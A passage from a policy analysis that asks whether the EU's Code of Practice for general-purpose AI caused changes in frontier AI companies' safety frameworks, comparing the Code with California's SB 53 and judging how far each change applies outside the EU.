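| Tests at set points in development | Anthropic ran full tests after a fourfold increase in effective training computation or six months of fine-tuning |
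| A decision on whether safeguards are adequate | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made it; at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed a report on safeguards |
| Security aimed at named attackers | Anthropic listed which attackers its stricter security standard covered and which it did not |
| A structured search for unknown risks | Little; Anthropic's policy specified no such search before release |
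| Coverage of harmful manipulation | None of the three had a threshold |

Most of the Code's basic method and some of its finer points were already familiar to these companies. For example, the Code forbids companies to store outside evaluators' test data without permission, and Anthropic gives evaluators access with settings that retain no data. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this was consistent with the institute's July 2025 findings.

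A framework can also share vocabulary with the Code without having taken it from the Code. Companies must explain in their Model Reports how far their security follows relevant guidance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the official text of the safety chapter, gives a RAND report on protecting model weights as an example of such guidance. But Google was using RAND's security levels five months before the Code appeared, so a reference to RAND in a later framework does not show that the Code influenced it.

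Meta set the best precedent for an open-ended search by holding workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designing new assessments if they found any.

### How much room there was to improve

The research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

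SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, so a low score does not mean that a company broke the Code. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion.

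| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could have improved its governance section without the Code by copying much of it from a rival. It had less to copy on risk analysis, where the best existing practices, combined, scored only 39%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. New material on which risks are acceptable is therefore somewhat better evidence of the Code's influence than new material on governance. The Code requires criteria for acceptable risk, but OpenAI's and Google's 2026 texts still don't define the acceptable level.

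The SaferAI scores and the Future of Life Institute's comparison predate the 2026 documents, so they cannot measure the improvement since. The institute's summer 2026 index covers updated frameworks, but it assesses companies' safety more broadly. Zhu's study of revisions also covers 2026, but it counts changes and does not score the revised frameworks. Scoring the new texts on SaferAI's 65 criteria would give a much better before-and-after comparison.

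### Google's first revision after the Code

Google's version 3.0 is the framework whose timing best suggests that the Code had an influence. Google published it on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code and a week before California's governor signed SB 53. The Californian bill was already public, but the new wording in version 3.0 comes from the Code.

| Subject | The Code | Google, version 2.0 | Google, version 3.0 |
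|---|---|---|---|
| How safeguards may fail | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | No such list | The same three verbs |
| Protecting model weights | "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" | Not mentioned | The same phrase |
| Accepting risk | Requires stated criteria | A governance body approves a safety case | Adds a summary of "risk acceptance criteria" |
| Reviewing the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner on reasonable grounds | "Periodically" | At least yearly, or sooner on nearly the same grounds |
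| Manipulation | Compulsory risk | Not covered | Exploratory threshold |

Google DeepMind (2025) described the revised process as systematic risk identification, analysis of capabilities and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Those steps follow the order of the Code's second, third and fourth commitments, so Google almost certainly took the phrases from the Code.

The Code's effect on what Google promised is less clear. Version 3.0 added the manipulation threshold, but it dropped a sentence from version 2.0 saying that Google might put deployment or further development "on hold" until it had adequate safeguards. The new acceptance criteria may imply the same thing, though less plainly.

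In version 3.0 of its framework, Google promised to assess whether the framework was appropriate for managing "systemic risk", the AI Act's term. Google changed this to "significant and severe risk" in version 3.1, the latest, so anyone who reads only that version would probably underestimate how much the Code shaped the framework.

### What California's law explains

METR published one version of its template framework before SB 53 became law and another afterwards, which helps separate the effects of the two laws. METR based the August 2025 version mainly on the Code. In November it added material from SB 53 and a key showing which passages derive from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which directly from neither.

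METR's August version already covered risk tiers, safeguards, outside evaluators, model reports, responsibility for risk and yearly reviews, so a company could have written nearly all of such a document just to meet the Code. In November, METR added a section on reports about risks from internal use and cited SB 53 as the source of the duty to describe how a company incorporates standards and industry best practice.

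Because the Code's requirements overlap with California's, it is hard to attribute changes to either one. A company that California law required to describe its governance would probably have done so without the Code.

| Subject | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the framework | A summary, only where necessary | Required |
| Thresholds and safeguards for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Required | The framework must describe the company's approach to catastrophic risks |
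| Internal governance | Required | The framework must describe it |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | The framework must describe how the company uses third parties |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | No separate report | Required, for the state |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | Not covered |
| Estimates of when models will reach higher tiers | Required | Not required |
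| Six-monthly reports on the most capable models | Required, with exceptions | Not required |

SB 53 is a more likely reason than the Code for OpenAI's public account of its incident procedure. According to METR's key, the Code requires a Framework to describe who is responsible for risk and how the company meets Commitments 2 to 6, which run from identifying risks to securing models. Incident reporting comes under Commitment 9, so a company can follow the Code without describing its incident procedure in its Framework, but SB 53 requires that description.

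SB 53 is also the better explanation for the publication of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents, since some other signatories published nothing new.

### Changes that only the Code explains

Several changes have no plausible origin in SB 53:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google added harmful manipulation to the risks they cover.
- OpenAI adopted a six-month schedule for reviewing its Model Reports.
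- OpenAI promised to look for failures to follow its framework and to plan how to correct them, specifically for the Code.
- OpenAI gave the board of its Irish company oversight of systemic risk.
- xAI adopted the Code's term "systemic risk acceptance criteria".

Harmful manipulation offers the strongest evidence that the Code caused a change, because two of the companies had recently considered the subject and decided against covering it. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous. But the Future of Life Institute noted that, after consulting experts, Anthropic concluded the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. OpenAI had decided in April 2025 to stop checking models for persuasion risks before release, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

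By the end of May 2026, both companies covered manipulation in documents they had written to comply with the law, but not in their voluntary policies. Legal duty explains this difference much better than improved models or new research do. If those had changed the companies' minds, the companies would probably have added the risk to their voluntary policies too.

The evidence that the Code caused the change is slightly weaker for Google because it has only one framework. Google may have wanted to cover manipulation anyway, and it gave the risk a threshold with safeguards attached, which is more than OpenAI did. Still, Google used the Code's name for the risk and added the risk in the same revision in which it borrowed much of the Code's language.

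### Google's higher security level

It is harder to tell whether the Code caused the security change in version 3.1. Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, a company must name the attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and outsiders not backed by a state. Google had recommended RAND's Security Level 2 for its thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In version 3.1, it raised this to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples of these measures include background checks, isolated environments and checks for tampering with training data, all of which are listed in the Code's appendix on insider threats. The Code therefore probably influenced the change, but other influences are possible. Under SB 53, companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer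 by insiders or outsiders, and Google added "unauthorized modification" to its own description of the danger in the same version. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, notes that people increasingly recognise insider threats as a serious risk for AI companies, and this alone could have led Google to make the change. The change also doesn't prove that Google's security improved, because Google says in version 3.1 that its baseline controls already include background checks and that its security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends.

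### More capable models

Frontier models improved greatly between the Code's publication and the 2026 revisions, and companies would have needed stronger safeguards with or without European law. Some had begun adding them under their older rules. In its comparison of safeguards, the Future of Life Institute recorded three cases:

- Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its stricter ASL-3 standard.
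- OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological and chemical risk to GPT-5.
- Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro more often and sped up its safeguards after the model reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks.

All three companies had defined these levels before the Code appeared. OpenAI's 2026 response to GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern, since the company attributed it to the Preparedness Framework.

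More capable models are a good explanation for stronger safeguards and new thresholds on automated research, but not for a six-month reporting schedule or an Irish board's oversight. They also affect every leading developer, so a change that only signatories made needs another explanation.

### What Meta did without signing

Meta is the most useful comparison because it refused to sign the Code but revised its framework during the same period. In July 2025, the risks it treated as most urgent were cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. By April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* had added loss of control as a third area, but it did not include harmful manipulation.

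| Subject | Meta's 2026 framework | Signatories' 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Added | Added or described in more detail |
| Harmful manipulation | Not one of the three areas | Added by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Reports on models | Promises a public preparedness report for each frontier release | Must send confidential Model Reports to the AI Office |
| Responsibility for decisions | Names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | OpenAI names an Irish board; Google names no decision-maker |
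| Outside experts | Involves them "where appropriate" | OpenAI "may" use them; Google involves them "as needed" |
| Risks from internal use | Will send summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | Covered to varying degrees |

Companies evidently did not need to sign the Code to address loss of control or explain their governance. Meta did not sign, but it explains who makes decisions more clearly than Google, a signatory. Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model or require more testing and safeguards. An internal governance function checks the company's risk management, and the board of directors oversees compliance.

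Google included a section called "Governance and accountability" in version 2.0 of its framework, left it out of version 3.0, and added a new governance section in version 3.1. Part of the new section repeats the Code's language about allocating responsibility, but SB 53 also requires companies to describe their governance. The Code may have influenced the wording more than the decision to include the section.

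Meta did not sign the Code, but its promise about outside experts is about as loose as those of OpenAI and Google, which did. The Code's own rule on outside experts is much firmer, so if it had shaped the signatories' public commitments, OpenAI's and Google's promises should be stricter than Meta's.

Meta is an imperfect comparison because the Code may have influenced it too. Article 55 and SB 53 both apply to Meta, and the AI Office uses the Code as a standard even for companies that have not signed it. Some of Meta's text also resembles the Code's, such as its promise that the Director of Alignment and Risk will have enough "human, financial, and computational resources". The comparison therefore tests the effect of signing better than the effect of the Code as a whole. Meta is also only one company, with its own reasons for choosing which risks to cover.

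### Grading the changes

In the table below, "clearly" means a company ties the change to the Code or EU law, or the other explanations fit badly. "Probably" means the timing or wording points to the Code, but the company could have had another reason. "Not shown" means another explanation is at least as good, though the Code may still have contributed.

| Change | Due to the Code? | Main reason |
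|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI cover manipulation | Clearly | Both had decided against it in 2025 and still leave it out of their voluntary policies |
| OpenAI's Model Report schedule, checks for broken rules and Irish board | Clearly | OpenAI ties them to EU requirements |
| Google's new wording on accepting risk and reviewing its framework | Clearly | It closely follows the Code and predates SB 53 |
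| xAI's "systemic risk acceptance criteria" | Clearly | The term comes from the Code |
| Google's manipulation threshold | Probably | It uses the Code's term, but Google gives no reason |
| Anthropic's tests of influence operations | Probably | They fit the Code's definition, but the US midterms were also a reason |
| Google's Security Level 2+ | Probably | The attackers and several measures match, but SB 53 and growing concern about insiders also fit |
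| xAI's removal of its numerical limit on dishonesty | Not shown | The Code requires measurable tiers and gave xAI no reason to drop a number |
| More detail on loss of control | Not shown | Meta made a similar change, SB 53 covers the risk, and models became more capable |
| Google's Tracked Capability Levels | Not shown | The Code requires a tier above what a model has reached, not an extra one below the critical level |
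| Governance sections | Not shown | SB 53 requires them, and Meta wrote a fuller one |
| Public descriptions of incident procedures | Not shown | SB 53 requires them, and OpenAI already had a procedure |
| Publication of separate compliance documents | Not shown | SB 53 requires publication; the Code usually does not |
| Use of outside evaluators | Not shown | The practice is older, and the public promises remain loose |
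| Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews | Not shown | Microsoft cites regulation without saying which |

xAI appears twice because the Code explains only half of what it did. It had to state criteria for accepting risk, but it could have kept its limit on dishonesty as one of them.

These grades may understate the Code's influence. AI companies commented on drafts in the months before publication, so some may have changed their policies in expectation of the final text. Such changes would look like prior practice here. A company may also have tightened only the confidential Framework it gives the AI Office.

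## Whether the changes apply outside the EU

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models in many countries, so a rule they adopt for the EU may also protect people elsewhere. If a company tests a model for manipulation because the Code requires it, a user in Brazil benefits as much as a user in France. A review of the result by the company's Irish board helps the Brazilian user only if the board can change something about the model both users share.

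### When companies apply EU rules everywhere

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) describes how EU standards spread to other markets without treaties or other governments' cooperation. Companies adapt to EU rules to sell there, then often follow the same rules elsewhere to avoid running two systems. This is the de facto Brussels effect; in the de jure version, other governments copy EU law.

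Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the de facto effect:

- the EU has a consumer market too large for companies to give up;
- it has institutions able to enforce its rules;
- it has the political will to make those rules strict;
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers;
- companies find it in their interest to behave the same way everywhere, which she calls non-divisibility.

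For frontier AI, enforcement is the weakest of the first four conditions because the AI Office has a small safety staff. Non-divisibility matters most for explaining which rules spread, and Bradford gives several reasons for it. It can be legal. For example, two companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another. It can also be technical, when a company cannot separate its service by market, or economic, when a second version would cost too much. Some companies could separate their markets but choose not to, because customers elsewhere would resent getting less protection than Europeans.

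*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied this theory to the first draft of the AI Act. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the Code. In the paper's account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it compares the cost of offering its EU-compliant product everywhere with the cost of maintaining two versions.

Whether a company applies a change outside the EU depends largely on where in the production process the two versions would have to separate, or "fork". An early fork, such as training a second model on different data, is expensive, while a late one can be cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

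Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected rules on risk management, documentation, robustness and cybersecurity to spread outside the EU, because a risk management system costs a lot to set up but relatively little to extend. They cite an estimate that a quality management system under the draft AI Act would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The duties for general-purpose models were still under negotiation, so their detailed analysis covered high-risk uses such as medical devices and hiring. It can therefore only suggest what effect the Code might have.

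A closer precedent is the EU's earlier voluntary code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large technology companies applied worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung use it to show that a few dominant companies can adopt the same rules together, so that none of them is at a competitive disadvantage to the others.

They also thought EU-style AI rules might spread to California, though probably not to US federal law. California did pass SB 53, but that is weak evidence of a de jure effect because both SB 53 and the EU's rules built on companies' voluntary frameworks, as Williams and Freund note.

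### What can stay in Europe

Under the Code, a company's duties begin while it is still developing a model, and any care it takes in training that model also benefits users outside the EU. Many of its other duties are much easier to limit to the EU.

| Measure | Could a company limit it to the EU? | Who probably benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Only by offering a different model elsewhere | Everyone who uses the model |
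| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by keeping a second version of the model | Everyone who uses the model |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Hardly, since a stolen copy works anywhere | Everyone |
| Filtering requests and answers | Yes, by the user's location | Usually everyone, since the filter already exists |
| Sending and updating a Model Report | Yes | Mainly the AI Office |
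| Reporting an incident by a deadline | Yes | Mainly the AI Office |
| Giving a European board oversight | Yes | People in the EU, unless the board can affect the shared model |

It is least certain whether filters will be the same outside the EU. Anthropic blocks dangerous content partly with classifiers, separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model. It already varies its cybersecurity restrictions by user, letting security professionals apply for access to some otherwise restricted uses through its Cyber Verification Program. A company that can do this could presumably also relax a safeguard for everyone outside Europe, but it would have little reason to, because an attacker in another country can harm Europeans and the company's reputation just as easily.

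Documentation prepared for the EU can also have effects elsewhere. If a test for a Model Report reveals that users can trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, the company knows that the flaw exists everywhere it offers that model. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that companies might feel compelled to fix such problems globally, partly because a US court could hold the knowledge against them. They also speculate that this could give companies a reason to keep their European products and risk teams separate. Separation would hardly help a developer that offers the same model in the EU and the US, since the model would have the same flaw in both.

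If the rule on unacceptable risk made a company stop developing a model, the effect would be global, as in Bradford's example of a merger. But the AI Act governs the EU market, so a company that had to withhold a finished model there could still release it elsewhere. The Code's strongest restriction on releases might therefore protect only people in the EU.

### OpenAI

Readers can better judge how widely a company's changes apply by checking which models its text covers, which legal entity is responsible, whether its voluntary policy also changed, and whether the new practice appears in releases outside the EU.

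OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models that fall under either California's SB 53 or the EU's rules on systemic risk. OpenAI uses the same risk categories and tiers for both, so the framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk even for a large model released only in the United States. California may be unable to enforce the part on manipulation, because OpenAI presents the framework under SB 53 as its plan for what that law defines as catastrophic risks.

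SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If OpenAI trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sold it only in the United States, the framework would probably not cover it. The Preparedness Framework still could, because it does not depend on a computing threshold.

Some duties in the framework cover fewer models. OpenAI says it will update a Model Report when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, but only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". The next paragraph, on six-monthly reviews, refers to "our most capable frontier models" without that limit, but one of its exceptions cites the Code, so OpenAI most likely means EU models there too. The first version of each report is not limited to EU models, because OpenAI also uses it as its "Transparency Report" under SB 53.

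The framework makes OpenAI's Irish company responsible for compliance in the EU and an American one responsible for compliance in the United States, but it assigns no responsibility for users elsewhere. This omission matters less when OpenAI tests a model shared across regions than when it decides how to release that model.

OpenAI's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is older than the Code and does not track manipulation. But OpenAI says this policy led it to add safeguards to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore had a reason to protect users everywhere that did not depend on the Code. The practices that can be explained only by the Code, such as the Irish board's oversight, are mostly ones that OpenAI can limit to Europe.

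### Anthropic

Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it assesses and reduces risks "for our frontier models", without mentioning a region. It also does not name a separate European company or board in its public descriptions of the framework. The risk tiers, including those for manipulation and cyber offence, therefore appear to apply wherever Anthropic offers a model.

However, Anthropic calls its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy its "internal guidebook", which suggests that staff consult it first when making decisions. Employees can also report breaches of that policy through a dedicated anonymous channel. They can raise other safety concerns in a general forum, but Anthropic does not describe a similar channel for the compliance framework.

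Anthropic's practice on manipulation is broader than its voluntary policy. It published the results of its influence-operation tests in its models' public system cards. It ran the first of these tests on Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish the results if it had wanted to do only the minimum for the EU. The Code made manipulation a compulsory risk category, which has probably benefited users everywhere.

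### Google, xAI and Microsoft

Google revised its single general framework, so the manipulation threshold and the new security level apply to its models wherever it releases them. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the latest version refers to "Google", where earlier ones referred to "Google DeepMind". This could mean that the whole company, not just its research lab, has accepted the rules, but the framework does not name the legal entity responsible in the EU.

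Google kept its framework uniform across regions partly by leaving out duties that apply only in Europe, such as Model Reports and the Code's incident deadlines. It must still meet those duties, presumably through documents it has not published. A single public framework therefore extends its thresholds beyond the EU, but it can also make the European procedures harder to see.

xAI and Microsoft also revised a single framework each, and their changes show that a general document can spread weaker rules too. When xAI removed its limit on dishonesty, it left no other public policy in which the limit still applied. Microsoft's move to yearly reviews also applies everywhere. Bradford's theory predicts higher standards when the EU's rules are stricter than what a company does already. If a company was already doing more, adopting the legal minimum everywhere lowers its standard everywhere.

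### One document or two

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a separate voluntary policy lets them go beyond the law. Anthropic wants its policy to describe the best practices it can identify, even where they differ from legal requirements. OpenAI wants to keep developing its own definitions and methods.

Anthropic had a good legal reason to keep its more ambitious goals out of its SB 53 framework. In February 2026, it published a Frontier Safety Roadmap alongside its revised policy. One goal was to start "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic described the roadmap's goals as public but non-binding and promised to grade its own progress. If it had put them in its SB 53 framework, a failed experiment could have exposed it to a fine, and its lawyers would probably have advised it to aim lower.

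Researchers at GovAI have argued against separate compliance documents. They wrote in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need them, and a later review of Google's framework by one of the researchers "tentatively" welcomes Google's decision not to write one. When there are two documents, a reader has to compare them to find out which rule applies to a given model. Staff may also leave the document written for regulators to the lawyers.

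Whether a voluntary policy goes further depends on the subject. OpenAI's goes further on internal use because it requires safeguards inside the company once a model reaches the Critical level. Anthropic's goes further on transparency because it commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports. According to Williams and Freund, the information in those reports is broadly similar to what the Code and SB 53 require companies to give the authorities, so the main gain is that the public can read it. But Anthropic's voluntary policy covers fewer risks than its compliance framework.

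A company could get most of the benefits of both approaches by using one set of risks and thresholds for all its models and adding a short annex for the reports and deadlines each law requires. It could still publish its more ambitious goals separately, as Anthropic does with its roadmap.

### Whether companies loosened the voluntary policy

The main worry about separate documents is that a company will meet the legal minimum in one and weaken the other. OpenAI has not done this, because it has not revised the Preparedness Framework since the Code appeared. Anthropic is a better case for judging whether the worry is justified.

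When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments under competitive pressure. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause from its voluntary policy. The change shows that the law does little to protect promises made only in a voluntary policy.

Williams and Freund identified other ways the February 2026 version was weaker. Anthropic had previously committed to protecting the weights of some future models against theft by governments. It now instead recommended that standard, RAND's Security Level 4, for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

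Some evidence also counts against the worry. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective ones if the cost was comparable. Its earlier promises were weaker than many people thought, because a footnote had allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new version at first but became more positive after studying it, partly because they prefer an honest policy to one that a company will not follow.

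Anthropic wrote that it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. These reasons had little to do with the compliance framework and would have applied even if Anthropic had kept a single document.

Companies have also loosened their policies without having a separate compliance framework. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), by SaferAI's founder, describes how Anthropic removed insider threats from its ASL-3 security standard about ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that it had reconsidered the risk. Campos suspected that Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to protect against its own employees. This was in May 2025, before the Code was published and before Anthropic had a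 compliance framework. Google and xAI, which each have one framework, have dropped commitments too.

Having two separate documents therefore doesn't cause companies to weaken their policies, but it probably makes doing so easier. A company can cut a promise from one document and still point out that it complies with the law. Campos had hoped that the Code would end the "cherry picking" in which one developer covered persuasion and another covered cyberattacks, but at Anthropic it has ended only in the compliance framework.

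The fixed minimum is in the Code and Article 55, not in Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic has tended to copy new thresholds from its voluntary policy into that framework, so it could loosen a threshold in both, provided the result still satisfied the law. The Code requires protection against insiders, for example, whatever Anthropic's own standard covers. Since Anthropic cannot protect a model's weights only in Europe, that requirement should help users everywhere.

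### Differences between regions

None of the signatories' frameworks describes a model or safeguard that differs between the EU and other places because of the Code, which would be the most direct evidence that developers treat the EU separately. The frameworks do describe differences between users, such as extra cyber capabilities for trusted testers, and between internal and external use.

Anthropic made the opposite choice under another EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that Anthropic adds an invisible watermark to Claude's text, and origin information to supported image files, for users everywhere. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes this as carrying out its commitments under that code. Anthropic could probably have attached the image information only for European users,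 so this looks like a real Brussels effect.

The way companies mark AI-generated text is an imperfect guide to how they will apply the safety chapter outside the EU. Text written in Canada can reach a reader in Germany within seconds, so a company has a practical reason to mark everything. It has no similar reason to share an updated Model Report outside the EU. Marking also barely affects users, whereas a stricter filter might refuse some of their legitimate requests.

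A late or missing release in Europe would be evidence of a split only if the Code caused it. Other laws can also delay or prevent releases. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026), for instance, attributes delays to privacy rules. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that compliance costs might lead some developers to launch elsewhere first. The Code makes this slightly more attractive because a company that launches outside the EU first has more time to finish its Model Report.

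Meta, which did not sign the Code, may have tried a simpler form of separation. Campos recalled that Meta had added a notice to a model's download telling people not to deploy it in the EU "or something". He expected the AI Office to reject this as a way of complying. The notice would also be hard to enforce, since anyone who downloads the weights can copy them to a computer in Europe.

Stronger evidence of a split would be a system card that reported certain tests only for the European version of a model, or a filter that stopped working when a user appeared to be outside the EU. Outside researchers could test for such a filter by sending the same harmful requests from several countries and comparing how often the model refuses. They would need to repeat each request many times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

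### How far each change reaches

In the table, "global in text" means that the published rule covers a company's models whether or not it offers them in the EU, though the rule may cover only its largest models. "Global in practice only" means that the company does something for models used outside the EU but has made no firm public promise to do so. "Confined to compliance" means that the duty is tied to EU law or consists of dealings with the AI Office.

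| Change | Reach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation threshold | Global in text | It is in Google's only framework |
| Google's Security Level 2+ and Tracked Capability Levels | Global in text | Same framework, and a company cannot secure weights only in Europe |
| Google's new wording on accepting risk | Global in text | Same framework |
| OpenAI's manipulation category and loss-of-control tiers | Global in text | They cover models under either SB 53 or the EU's rules |
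| Anthropic's tiers for the Code's four risks | Global in text | Anthropic applies them to its "frontier models" without naming a region |
| Microsoft's move to yearly reviews | Global in text | It is in Microsoft's only framework, and it weakened the earlier promise |
| Anthropic's tests of influence operations | Global in practice only | The results are in general system cards, but the voluntary policy does not require the tests |
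| Outside evaluation of some OpenAI and Anthropic models | Global in practice only | Evaluators test the shared model, but the public promises are loose |
| OpenAI's updates to Model Reports | Confined to compliance | OpenAI ties them to models under the AI Act |
| OpenAI's plans to correct breaches of its framework | Confined to compliance | OpenAI promises them only for the Code |
| Oversight by OpenAI's Irish board | Confined to compliance | The board acts "for EU purposes" |
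| Incident reports to the AI Office | Confined to compliance | The deadlines are European, though a repair to the model can help everyone |
| xAI's "systemic risk acceptance criteria" | Unknown | xAI has one framework but has never explained its revisions |
| Anthropic's work on nuclear and radiological risks | Unknown | The compliance framework covers them, but the public record does not show what testing followed |
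| Measures that appear only in confidential Frameworks | Unknown | Only the companies and the AI Office can read them |
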